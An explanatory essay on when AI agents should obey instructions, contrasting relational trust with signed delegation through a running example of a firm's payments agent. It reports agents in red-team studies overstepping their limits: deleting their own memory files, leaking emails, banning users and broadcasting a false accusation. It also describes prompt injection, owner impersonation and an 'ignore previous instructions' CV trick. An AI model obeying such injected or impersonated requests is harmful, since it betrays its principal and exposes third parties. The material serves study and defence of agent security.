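# Should an AI agent's obedience depend on its history with whoever gives the instruction?

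## Who may instruct an agent: authenticity, authority and reliability

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can send email, make payments or run commands on a computer, often over many steps and without anyone watching each one. It reads a lot of text as it works, and much of it contains requests. These may come from the agent's owner, colleagues, customers, web pages, other agents, or strangers who have found the agent's email address. The agent has to act on some requests and ignore others, and its designers have to decide on what basis.

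An agent might accept an instruction on the basis of cryptographic provenance, meaning digital signatures that show who sent it and what the sender was permitted to ask for. It might also rely on relational trust, a willingness to rely on a source because past dealings with it went well or because others who know it speak well of it. People use both. A clerk pays out money on a manager's signature, and may also do a customer of ten years a favour that no rule provides for. It is much less clear whether an AI agent should ever act on relational trust.

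### How requests reach the model

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's basic loop with a cooking assistant. A user asks it to find a healthy dinner recipe and order the ingredients. The assistant searches a recipe database, asks the user to pick a dish, checks what is already in the pantry and orders the rest. At each step *t*, the model *f* samples its next action, *a*ₜ ~ *f*(· | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ), where *p* is the user's request, *Tr* is the running record of the assistant's actions and their results, and *M* is a memory that carries over from earlier sessions. The record and the memory can contain text written by anyone. Text from a recipe blog goes into *Tr*, and also into *M* if the assistant saves it.

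Here, a source is whoever or whatever a piece of text came from. The user is a source, and so are the blog, the pantry database and the assistant itself, which later rereads its own notes. Developers label each piece of text so that the model can tell a system message (standing instructions from whoever deployed it) from a user's message or a tool's output. These labels are not fully reliable. The model receives all the text as one stream, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models rely more on how a passage sounds than on its label.

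*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the difficulty to how language models work. A database engine handles commands and stored values as different kinds of thing, whereas a language model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text. In the article's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, which it may do. This is prompt injection, meaning text written into material the agent reads so that the agent will take it as an instruction.

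Models can also obey the wrong source when nobody is attacking them. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, conflicting instructions from five sources: the operator who deployed the agent, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved memory note. In one trial, each source asked for a different way of capitalising names in the output, and the small model Qwen3-8B followed the tool result. Order strongly affected which instruction the models followed, although it has no bearing on anyone's right to give one. When two conflicting lines shared one message, the first won in 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that followed either line, depending on the model. When each line had its own message, the first won in 23 to 63 per cent. By a keyword count, at most 2.92 per cent of replies flagged the conflict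 or hedged. The largest model had 122 billion parameters and the conflicts were mostly harmless, so these figures don't show how the strongest commercial models would treat a suspicious payment order.

An agent can't ignore every request outside the user's own messages, as an example in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) shows. An email asks when a company's next model will come out. If the user has asked for a summary of new mail, the agent should just report the question. If the user has asked the agent to answer new mail, it should deal with the request, subject to the company's rule against sharing project details with outsiders. Kariyappa and Suh rank messages by the channel they came through, with the system message on top, then the user, then the conversation history, then tool output. An instruction stands unless a higher-ranked one conflicts with it. This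 ranking settles many cases, but it doesn't distinguish between correspondents, because every email an agent fetches is tool output, whether the owner's accountant or a thief wrote it.

### Authenticity, authority and reliability

A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and whose instructions it should follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's published rules for its Claude models, uses the word in the same sense and treats instructions inside documents and tool results as information. Delegation is a principal's grant of authority to someone else, with a limited scope and an expiry. It can be informal, as when a user tells the agent to follow a recipe, an example from *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The user has then authorised the recipe's steps for cooking the dish, but would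 not have authorised a line in it about forwarding the user's mail.

Agents have been poor at distinguishing their principals from other people. For *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to break a group of agents that had their own email accounts, chat channels and command lines. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and controlled its permissions, but the agents complied with most requests from non-owners as long as the requests did not look plainly harmful. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person. The study tested for possible failures and did not estimate how often they occur. *Agents of Chaos* concludes that the agents failed because they had no working model of whom they served and tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, most recent or most coercive.

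Everyday talk of a "trusted" sender doesn't distinguish between authenticity, authority and reliability, though each can occur without the other two. A message is authentic if it comes from the source it names and nobody has altered it. A source has authority over an action if it has the right to have that action done. A source is reliable to the extent that acting on what it says is likely to turn out well.

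- A stranger writes under her real name, from her real address, and asks the agent to pay for an entry in a business directory that nobody reads. The message is authentic. She has no say over the money, and paying would waste it.
- An office manager may order stationery up to a fixed sum. One morning he sends the order from a colleague's account and, as usual, gets the quantities wrong. The order names someone who did not send it, and it turns out badly, yet he had every right to have stationery bought.
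- Somebody with unmistakable turns of phrase writes under a new invented name each month to warn of duplicate invoices, and has so far been right every time. The names are false and the writer may order nothing. The firm still does well to look at the invoices.

Authority is a relation between a source and an action, but it sounds like a quality of a person, so it is the term people most easily stretch. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to anyone. Siu and colleagues note that a request to delete a certain file can be routine tidying from one source and sabotage from another, even when the wording is identical. In *PIPES* (2026), a design for checking the material an agent reads, text gains no authority from appearing inside a response that the agent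 had permission to fetch. To allow for the many requests in ordinary mail, the design raises an alarm only when text is written to control the agent or to pass as coming from another source, or when it contains details that its source should not be supplying.

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) also separate these matters in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where identification, authentication and authorization have their own headings. Under authorization, they raise two questions that confirming the requester's identity does not answer: how an agent might prove its authority to perform a specific action, and how to handle cases where it acts on someone else's behalf.

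### Maya's accounts

Maya owns a small firm and has put an agent in charge of its accounts. The agent reads the firm's mail, keeps the ledger and can order payments from the bank. Maya is its principal. Three other people write to it.

Tomas is a supplier. For two years his invoices have been correct and his deliveries on time, and the agent has records of this. He has no authority over payments. Lena is an accountant whom Maya hired yesterday. She has a signed delegation from Maya to order payments up to 2,000, but no history with the agent. A third person is an impostor who writes under Maya's name. The impostor has no authority and no record of good dealings, but can use Maya's record if the agent accepts the name.

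In the study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher changed a chat display name to match the name of the agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed that the user number was wrong and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where the agent had no access to the earlier conversation. This time the agent accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and let the impostor reassign administrative access.

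Tomas's position has a parallel in the same study. An agent called Mira had a genuine and pleasant correspondence with a researcher about research, but they had never discussed who could access or move its files. When the researcher asked, Mira moved a file and showed them its directories. A second agent, which had refused the same person, warned Mira that the requests followed a pattern. Mira then wrote that being a legitimate research correspondent did not make someone's system requests legitimate.

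What may each of them get the agent to do? Tomas might ask to have his invoice paid a week early because his rent is due, or ask for a deposit of 500 on an order that Maya has not yet placed. Lena might ask the agent to send 1,500, which is within her limit, to an account the firm has never paid before, or 2,100, which is over her limit, to a firm it pays every month. The impostor, writing in Maya's usual brisk style, might ask for a transfer before noon. A sensible human bookkeeper would probably know how to answer each request, and would probably give some weight to two years of dealing with Tomas in at least one case.

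The law has long dealt with a similar problem. Lawyers use "agent" for a person who can bind a principal in dealings with others, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out how a principal may become bound. Actual authority comes from the principal, expressly or by implication. Ostensible authority can arise without an express grant, when the principal's words or conduct have represented to a third party that someone has authority and the third party has reasonably relied on that. Lena has express authority. On the facts so far, Tomas has no authority of any kind, and his two good years do not help him because they are his conduct, not Maya's. If Maya had let Tomas set his own payment dates all that time and never objected, his authority would be arguable. The comparison is loose, since the party relying on appearances here is Maya's own software rather than an outsider, but it separates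 how Tomas has behaved from what Maya has let him do, two histories that are easy to confuse.

### Obeying and believing

An agent obeys an instruction when it does something because the source asked for it, and believes a claim when it takes something as true because the source stated it. Qu and colleagues describe a separate failure for each. In attribution confusion, the agent mistakes a line in someone's data for a command from its user. In judgment manipulation, a claim sways the agent without any command. For example, a reviewing agent rates a paper higher because the paper contains a sentence saying that leading experts regard it as the best work in the field.

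They give a precise test for the second failure. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the material the agent must read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) its decision. Let δ be added text that does not change the right answer, such as the boast about leading experts. A sound agent satisfies *J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*), meaning that the added text does not change its decision. Defences against false commands do not guarantee this. Qu and colleagues credit CaMeL, a system that plans its tool calls from the user's request alone, with fully keeping injected commands out, but they find that what the model reads can still distort its assessments.

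Suppose Maya has told her firm's agent to pay Tomas's invoices as they fall due, and the agent then receives a message in Tomas's name giving new bank details. The message contains no order, but if the agent believes it, the next payment will go to the new account under Maya's standing instruction. If someone other than Tomas wrote it, the firm loses the money. Someone with no authority over the agent can therefore redirect a payment if the agent believes them. The agent cannot solve this by disbelieving everyone who lacks authority, because it would then be unable to accept invoices.

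Zhou and Zhang usefully distinguish information that settles a choice within an agent's existing permission from information that would widen that permission. In their example, an agent has permission to send a report to a partner. A trusted directory lists the partner's contact as Alice, which is evidence for a choice the user has already permitted. A retrieved document contains a request to copy in Bob as well. That would be a new disclosure, so the agent needs approval from someone with the right to give it. Tomas's new bank details are hard to classify this way, because they could be a detail of a payment Maya has already ordered or a new recipient.

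The two notions are closest when the claim is itself about permission. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow in which a source may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a confidential draft has been approved for release. The answer has the form of a report, but it determines whether the draft is released. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes experiments in which a message tells the agent that it may now modify a protected test, although the standing rule has not changed. The study treats this as a probe for deception, since a message that claims permission is not an authenticated grant. It also cites work by Cerruti and colleagues on false permissions that are stored in an agent's memory and that the agent later acts on as if they were legitimate. Suppose Tomas, who has never told the agent anything untrue, writes, "Maya says to go ahead with the deposit." If the agent goes ahead because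 it believes that Maya said this, it has in effect obeyed Tomas.

### What history might be allowed to do

History here means the record of past dealings with a source and what others report about that source. The question is whether history may give a source authority, may only change how closely the agent checks an instruction that already has authority, or may do neither.

An agent's history with someone could give that person authority, change only how the agent checks their instructions, or do neither. Suppose two suppliers, Tomas and one the agent doesn't know, have no authority over payments and ask for the same deposit in the same words. If the agent pays Tomas and refuses the other, history has created authority. Now suppose two accountants with identical delegations order the same payment of 1,500. One has held the post for five years, and the other is Lena. If the agent pays on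 the first accountant's word but telephones Maya about Lena's order, history has changed only the checking. If history did neither, the agent would treat the two suppliers alike and the two accountants alike.

Some uses of history are not in dispute. If Maya writes "pay our usual supplier", the agent knows from past dealings that she means Tomas. She could also give permission based on history, for example by letting any supplier with two clean years draw deposits of up to 500. Tomas's authority would then come from Maya, and his record would only show that he met her terms. The hard case is when nobody with authority has set such a rule and the agent has only the record.

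Existing proposals differ in how strict they are. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, would allow an action when the ratio of trust to risk is above a threshold, refer it to a human when the ratio is middling, and block it when the ratio is low. In their formula, trust means confidence in the agent's own state and in the origin of its data, not in a supplier's record. If a designer also counted Tomas's two-year record as trust, a small enough deposit would be paid even though Maya had granted no authority. David C reports a much stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of a given party while it handles that party's information. Under that rule, Tomas's mail could never trigger a payment, however good his record. Taken literally, the rule would also stop the agent from reading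 and paying his genuine invoice in the same step.

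## What a signature proves about an instruction, and what it does not

Lena wants the agent to pay 1,500 to a firm it has never paid before. She has worked for Maya for one day, so the agent has no record of her, and the justification for the payment has to come with the order. A digital signature can provide much of that justification, but only together with several other pieces of evidence, each of which proves something different.

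### Signing Lena's payment order

Lena starts with a key pair, two large numbers that a program on her computer generates together. She keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely, since nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one. To sign the order, her program computes its digest, a short number derived from the whole text, and combines the digest with her private key to produce the signature.

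A tool gate checks the signature. It is a fixed check outside the language model, and an action goes ahead only if it passes. The gate computes the digest of the order as it arrived and uses Lena's public key to see whether the signature matches. If someone has changed 1,500 to 7,500 on the way, the digest differs and the check fails. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, call this property integrity, meaning that for a chosen message *x*, nobody without the private key can compute a *y* that the public key turns back into *x*.

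So far the check shows only that somebody with access to a particular private key signed these exact words. To connect the key to a person, Maya signs a certificate, a short statement that a given public key is Lena's. In a large organisation, the signer would be a certification authority, an office that everyone there trusts to issue certificates. As Lampson and colleagues point out, anyone you trust to tell you which key is Lena's can also pose as Lena, by issuing a certificate for a key of their own. And the gate can check Maya's signature only if it already holds Maya's public key, so at some point a person has to install a first key by hand, without a signature to verify it.

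The certificate establishes who Lena is but gives her no authority over the firm's money. So Maya also signs a delegation that lets the holder of Lena's key order payments of up to 2,000 until a set date. If that limit applies to each payment separately, Lena can order ten payments of 1,500 in a morning. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for checking the authority of people, organisations and agents, addresses this by reserving each amount against both a per-transaction limit and a running total before it issues a single-use credential.

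A thief who copies Lena's signed order could send it again next week, and the signature would still be valid. Engineers call this a replay. To prevent it, the order needs a date and a unique number, and the gate needs a list of the numbers already used. Lampson and colleagues note that the system has to guarantee that a command acts at most once. A statement about who owns a key can safely arrive twice, provided it is recent.

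The other problem is revocation. If Maya dismisses Lena on Friday, the signature on the delegation is still valid on Monday, so the gate needs a way to check whether Maya has withdrawn it. Maya can publish a list of withdrawn delegations, or she can sign only short-lived ones and keep renewing them. Lampson and colleagues built a system that used the second method, with delegations that expired after about 30 minutes. Frequent renewal requires a machine that is always online, which is hard to secure, so they required both a long-lived certificate from an authority that is normally offline and a short-lived countersignature from an online server. An attacker who takes over the server can delay a revocation but cannot create new authority.

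With all this in place, Lena's order for 1,500 goes through even though the payee is new, and her order for 2,100 fails even though the firm pays that payee every month. The gate checks whether each order is authentic and whether Lena has the authority to give it, but it cannot check whether the firm owes the money.

### The "speaks for" relation

Lampson and colleagues put this reasoning into a small logic. Its basic relation is "speaks for", written A ⇒ B. If A speaks for B, we may treat anything A says as though B had said it. A and B can be people, keys, machines, groups or job titles. A key "says" whatever carries a valid signature made with it.

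New "speaks for" facts come from the handoff rule: if A says that B speaks for A, then B does speak for A. Someone who already speaks for A can make the same grant on A's behalf. Nobody else can, so authority always starts from the party who has it. Lampson and colleagues mention a restricted version of the relation that covers only certain statements, and Lena's case needs that version:

1. Maya's key ⇒ Maya. (Whoever set up the gate installed this.)
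2. Maya's key says: Lena's key ⇒ Maya, for payments up to 2,000. (This is the delegation.)
3. Lena's key ⇒ Maya, for payments up to 2,000. (This follows from 1 and 2 by the handoff rule.)
4. Lena's key says: pay 1,500 to this account. (This is the signed order.)
5. Maya says: pay 1,500 to this account. (This follows from 3 and 4.)

The conclusion follows even if Maya has never seen the order. It holds only while all its premises hold, so if the delegation expires at noon, the permission to pay does too.

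No chain of statements leads from Tomas to Maya, and two years of correct invoices do not add a link. Signed receipts for those deliveries would prove that the deliveries took place, which is a fact about his reliability. The impostor has Maya's name but not her key, so the derivation fails at the first step. When Tomas writes "Maya says to go ahead with the deposit", the gate has only his statement that Maya says so. Lampson and colleagues call this quoting and write it as Tomas | Maya. They warn that the person quoting could be mistaken or lying.

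For delegation, they prefer the compound form "Lena for Maya", which keeps both names. Maya has to offer the delegation and Lena has to accept it, because every order then has the authority of both. The compound form also leaves a better record, because if the gate wrote down only "Maya ordered this payment", nobody could later tell which orders were Lena's.

### Signed delegation for AI agents

Many agents today leave a poor record of who acted, because they log in to other services with their user's own credentials and every log shows the user. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a post by Darinor on a security blog, gives the example of an agent that a malicious web page has tricked into exporting a customer list at two in the morning. The log shows a legitimate employee running a legitimate export. An internet standard from 2020, RFC 8693, allows a token (a small signed record that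 a program presents to gain access) to name both the person who delegated and the agent that acts. The token can also list a chain of such delegations, but the standard doesn't require the receiving service to check the chain. Darinor describes an attack that exploits this gap, reported to the standard's working group in February 2026. A compromised go-between submits two genuine tokens from unrelated delegations, and the server issues a properly signed token for a delegation that never happened.

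Proposals from 2025 onwards try to link the user, the agent and the permission more firmly. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) uses three tokens, one identifying the user, one identifying the agent, and a delegation token that the user signs. The delegation token contains digests of the other two, so nobody can detach and reuse it with a different agent. It also sets out the scope and an expiry time or a place to check for revocation. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), an extension of a common login standard, covers longer chains. A service must validate every link, and no link may pass on more permission than the one before it held.

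In CAPMAS, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, a language model may help choose the scope of a delegation. The model can still grant too much at the start, but the token is designed so that later holders can only narrow the grant. Another system, MiniScope, keeps the reusable credentials with an intermediary, so an agent that falls for a prompt injection has none to give away.

The closest parallel to Lena's order is in payments. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which Google developed, lets an agent shop while its user is away. The user first signs an open mandate, which limits what the agent may buy and how much it may pay, and includes the agent's public key. When the agent has found something, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase. The merchant and the payment companies check that the closed mandate meets the constraints in the open one. The open mandate should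 expire as soon as the task allows, and the agent may not use it for a second purchase unless the first has been rejected. AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. Deterministic code must do all the validation and display the screen on which the user gives consent.

In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets standards for logging in, formed a working group on agent authentication and took in AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent scheme. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes the two as complementary, with AP2 standardising how people express consent and delegation, and Verifiable Intent turning that consent into evidence that a bank or merchant can check in a dispute without relying on anyone's private logs.

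These schemes mostly protect outsiders from agents by letting a merchant or a database check what an agent may do. Maya has the opposite problem, because her agent has to check what the people who write to it may ask. The same signatures serve both purposes, but a firm that adopts AP2 for its agent's purchases still has to decide whose emails the agent should act on.

### Agents without authentication

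The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested had few of these mechanisms. They ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and used either Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 as the underlying model. They could edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions.

The agent that caught a changed display name in one channel was fooled by one in a new channel, where it had no earlier user number to compare and relied on the name and the tone of the messages. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's number, which never changes on the chat service Discord, into the agent's standing instructions so that the check works in every channel. That would fix the problem on Discord, where the company in effect vouches for the number, but it wouldn't help with email. A researcher later exploited the same weakness by posing as the owner and telling the agent about an invented emergency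 involving a named man. The agent sent the accusation to its whole mailing list within minutes.

The researcher who obtained the 124 email records did so without posing as the owner. He complained about a technical fault, turned down each remedy the agent offered, accused it of breaching privacy and said that time was running out. Then he asked for a table of all recent emails, saying it would be quicker to filter a list. The agent supplied it and, when asked, also gave him the text of nine emails unrelated to him. Another agent refused a researcher's direct request for a social security number, but when asked to forward the whole email, it did so with the number, a bank account and medical details still in it. Better authentication alone would have changed little in either case. The agents needed an enforced rule about which requests a non-owner may make.

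In a third kind of failure, which took longer to set up, a non-owner persuaded an agent called Ash to write a "constitution" with him for running its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the document was on an outside website where the non-owner could keep editing it. He added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. He also added a table of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server when he asked it to enforce the bans. Ash also shared the link with another agent unprompted. If Ash had stored a digest of the text it first agreed to, it could have detected any later edit. This would have protected the document's integrity but not made it legitimate, because Ash's owner had never approved even the first version.

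The agents also refused many requests. One researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast a fake system update with encoded instructions for other agents. The agent decoded the text and refused. It also refused when the instructions came in an image, when the researcher typed commands that supposedly switched off its safety settings, and when he wrapped requests in tags suggesting administrator rights, in more than fourteen variations. An agent declined to forge the sender's address on an email, despite flattery and assurances that it was only an exercise. Another refused to alter stored emails directly on the server, even after a researcher pointed out that it technically could.

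One of these successes relied on a flawed check. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that a thief had taken over the owner's Discord and email accounts. Both agents rejected the claim. They sent a message to the owner's Discord account asking whether he still controlled it, and took the yes they received as proof. A thief in control of the account would have given the same answer. The agents happened to be right, but an owner who really had lost his accounts could not have convinced them. One remedy is a separate key that the owner stores offline from the start and uses only to revoke the others.

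Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded. Still, an attacker can usually try as often as he likes.

### Requests, proofs and the authority cut

If a system relies on signatures to verify instructions, it matters where the system checks them and whether the model's own judgement of a credential can replace that check. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this in teams of agents that pass messages to each other. Its example is a 100-dollar expense claim that is listed as not approved in the firm's records but described as approved in a message.

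They describe such a system with three graphs. The communication graph records which agents can deliver messages to which others. The authorization graph lists, for each protected action, the groups of signers who can jointly approve it. The execution graph records who can request the action and whether the tool checks a proof before carrying it out. An agent that passes on a signed approval is part of the communication graph, but that doesn't give it the right to sign one.

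The tool's check is a formula. Let *x* be the action, π the proof that comes with the request, *S*(π) the set of different people whose valid signatures it contains, and 𝒬ₓ the list of sufficient groups. Then

Verifyₓ(π) = 1 exactly when Bindₓ(π) and Fresh(π) hold and there is a group *Q* in 𝒬ₓ with *Q* ⊆ *S*(π).

"Bind" means that the signatures cover this specific action, object, version and scope. "Fresh" means that the proof is within its time limits. A proof can be fresh even if the approval no longer reflects the facts.

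Zhu and colleagues derive the authority cut, κ(*x*) = min |*Q*|, from the list of sufficient groups. It is the size of the smallest one, so an attacker must compromise at least that many signers to produce a valid proof of something false. If large payments at Maya's firm need only her signature, the only sufficient group is {Maya} and the cut is 1. If the firm instead requires any two of Maya, Lena and an outside auditor, the sufficient groups are {Maya, Lena}, {Maya, auditor} and {Lena, auditor}, and the cut is 2. A thief with Lena's key counts as one signer no matter how many times he signs. If Maya then adds, for convenience, a rule that her signature alone is also enough, the cut falls back to 1 because {Maya} is again the smallest sufficient group.

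The number is reliable only if each key is under separate control, honest signers don't sign claims they have no grounds for, and the gate itself is sound. If the auditor leaves her key on Lena's laptop, whoever steals the laptop can sign for both of them.

Zhu and colleagues then tested how models respond to credentials, using artificial office tasks in matched pairs. Each pair contained one true claim and one false claim, but the visible text was identical, so no model could tell them apart. In an experiment with 24 tasks, adding an authenticated delegation made Claude Sonnet 5 choose the protected action on false claims 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points more often, and Nemotron 3 Super 33.3 to 37.5 points more often. Action on true claims rose about as much, and the gap between true and false claims never exceeded 4.2 points in either direction. These models gave weight to the credential,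 which is reasonable if the question is who may approve an expense, but harmful if the person approving it is lying.

That experiment combined proof of identity with permission to act. A later experiment with 60 tasks presented identity without permission, and its results were much less orderly. The table shows the percentage of false claims for which each model chose the protected action.

| What came with the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
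|---|---|---|---|
| No signature | 0 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
| Verified identity, no permission | 0 | 0 | 98.3 |
| Credential out of date or out of scope | 0 | 0 | 46.7 |
| Details with no bearing on authority | 0 | 83.3 | 95.0 |

Nemotron acted less often when shown a verified identity and more often when shown irrelevant details in a similar format. Llama acted on nearly everything, but less often with a bad credential than with none. Only Claude's behaviour would satisfy a security engineer, but it never acted, whether the claims were true or false, so the test can't show whether it read the credentials.

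The case for a tool gate is clearest in a third experiment, where every request rested on an invalid proof. Nemotron asked for the protected action in 52.1 per cent of trials, Llama in 54.2 per cent, GPT-5.4 in 0.8 per cent and Claude in none. The gate carried out none of these requests because it is built to reject invalid proofs, so the informative result is how many it had to reject. A model can detect an old date or the wrong signer's name in the text it reads, but not a signature that fails to match. In a related test of ten kinds of defect, only the replay of an old proof reduced requests by a large margin in at least three of the four models.

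A gate that checks proofs doesn't help when the proof is valid but the claim is false. Zhu and colleagues tested this only with Llama, the one model that passed their entry checks. No false claims went through until the number of compromised signers reached a threshold, the authority cut, after which all of them did. Requiring more signatures makes this harder for an attacker, but it may also keep agents from acting on true claims. In another experiment, under a two-of-three rule, Claude acted on only 0.8 per cent of true claims.

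### Valid signatures on harmful instructions

An honest signer can be compromised if someone steals the key or finds a way to use it without taking it. On 11 May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of TanStack, a widely used family of JavaScript packages, through the project's own release system. These versions carried attestations, which are signed records of the source code and build system that produced a package. SLSA (2026), the project behind a graded standard for such records, confirmed in its analysis that the attestations were valid and called them indistinguishable from those on genuine packages.

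The attacker proposed a change to the project's code from a separate copy, and a misconfigured test process ran the proposed code with the real project's rights. That code planted files in a shared cache of downloaded components that the release process would later reuse. When the next release ran, the planted code read a login token from the build machine's memory and used it to sign and publish 84 malicious files across 42 packages. All had attestations naming the correct source, builder and process. According to GitLab, the software they contained stole more credentials.

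The packages' attestations were at Level 2 of the standard, the level that the registry's built-in attestations reach. Several reports had said Level 3, which SLSA corrected. Level 2 authenticates the record but doesn't require the build system to isolate one build from another or keep the signing credentials out of a build's reach. Level 3 requires both and would have blocked this route. But even Level 3 shows only that the system faithfully turned the source code into a package, so malicious source code would yield a malicious package with a valid record. The most useful clue was that packages had appeared during both release runs even though the runs ended in failure. An alert for that combination would have caught the attack within minutes.

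Maya's firm could have the same problem on a small scale. If malware on Lena's laptop can use her private key, the orders it signs are as valid as hers. The lesson from Level 3 applies fairly directly here, so the program that reads untrusted material should not be able to reach the key. An agent that opens strangers' email and keeps a signing key in its own workspace breaks this rule.

An attacker may not need the key if he can get its holder to use it for him. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic case, which he calls a nearly true story, from a company that sold computing time. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the administrators had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.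 One user named the billing file as his output file. He didn't have permission to write to it, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

Hardy traces the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had one permission from the administrators and another from the user who ran it, but it had no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Checking for forbidden file names would not have fixed this, because the list would have to grow with every new sensitive file. His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and carries the permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for his output file. He had none for the billing file, so he could not have pointed the compiler at it.

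An agent that handles other people's mail is in the compiler's position. If it accepts new bank details from a message in Tomas's name, it applies Maya's permission to an account that someone else supplied. Maya's valid signature on the agent's general permission to pay does not prevent this. In Hardy's scheme, Maya would give the agent a capability to pay Tomas only at the account she had approved. The agent could report a new account number to her, but could not pay it until she issued a new capability. The drawback is that she would have to deal with every change of account herself, including the legitimate ones.

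The hardest case is a valid signature on an instruction the signer hasn't read. It requires no theft and no trick on the signing system. Suppose Maya receives an email from a stranger, doesn't read to the end, and forwards it to her agent with the note "please deal with this". She signs the message, as she signs everything. The stranger's text contains, far down, an instruction to send the firm's customer list to an outside address. The signature is valid for the entire message, and Maya really did send it.

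Quoting, as Lampson and colleagues define it, correctly separates the message into Maya saying "please deal with this" and Maya saying that a stranger says "send the customer list". Only the first is her instruction. But an ordinary signature covers the whole text without marking where her words end and the stranger's begin. If the agent has to infer that from the email's layout and tone, it is making the kind of guess that prompt injection exploits. Forwarding is less of a problem when the original carries its own signature. If Maya forwards an order that Lena signed, the gate can check Lena's key just as if the order had come directly from Lena.

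A sender can also avoid the ambiguity by signing something narrower than an email. Under AP2, the user approves a structured record of a purchase, or of the limits on one, using a screen that no language model controls. That record doesn't include text from forwarded messages. This works well for payments, which have an amount, a payee and a date. It's harder to see an equivalent for Maya's "please deal with this", which leaves the agent to decide what needs doing.

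## How past dealings and acquaintances become a measure of trust

Tomas has no delegation from Maya and can offer the agent only his two-year record. Before the agent can use that record, somebody has to decide what it is evidence of and how to express it as a number.

### Trust, predictability and a friendly tone

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, expecting them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. In relational trust, you are willing because of the source's record or acquaintances. If the agent pays Tomas a deposit of 500 that nobody can get back, the firm is vulnerable to him. The agent needs to trust him much less if a bank holds the deposit until the goods arrive.

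Mayer and colleagues trace trustworthiness to three qualities that can vary independently. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do the other party good, apart from any profit. Integrity is keeping to principles that the other party finds acceptable. Tomas's deliveries are good evidence that he can supply stationery, and his accurate invoices are some evidence of integrity. Both are weak evidence of benevolence, because the firm paid him every time. Nor do they show that he would be good at deciding when the firm should pay its bills, because that is a different domain.

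Trust also differs from predictability. In an example from the same paper, a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, and for that reason nobody brings him any. Good conduct can be predictable because outside controls enforce it, and it may stop when the controls do. Perhaps Tomas's invoices were correct because someone at the firm checked every one. In that case, an agent that stopped checking them because of his good record would remove what kept them correct.

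Friendly correspondence is even weaker evidence. A hundred warm messages reveal little about whether someone can be trusted if nothing was at stake in them, yet they could easily sway an agent built on a language model. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025), which compares ways agents might come to trust each other, points out that these models tend to tell people what they want to hear and that small nudges can shift them over a conversation. Mayer and colleagues describe a related trait in people, the propensity to trust, which is how readily someone trusts others before knowing anything about them. Two agents with identical records of Tomas could treat him differently because their underlying models differ in this respect. An agent that counts his dealings at least leaves his tone out of its assessment.

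### Counting Tomas's dealings

A common way to count is the beta reputation estimate. If a source has had *s* good dealings with the agent and *f* bad ones, the estimated chance that the next one will be good is

(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

Tomas has 18 good dealings and none bad, so he scores 19/20, or 0.95. One bad delivery would lower his score to 19/21, or about 0.90. Lena has no history, so she scores 1/2, as does any stranger. That is a high score for a stranger who writes in asking for money.

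The formula comes from a model in which each source has a fixed but unknown probability of dealing well, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first dealing. After *s* good and *f* bad dealings, the probability follows a beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *f* + 1, and the estimate above is the average of that distribution.

The average doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A supplier with 94 good dealings and 4 bad ones also scores 0.95, but the model gives a 95 per cent chance that the supplier's true rate is above roughly 0.91, compared with 0.85 for Tomas. The agent still needs to pay attention at a score of 0.95, because the chance that Tomas's next 18 dealings will all be good is 19/37, barely better than even.

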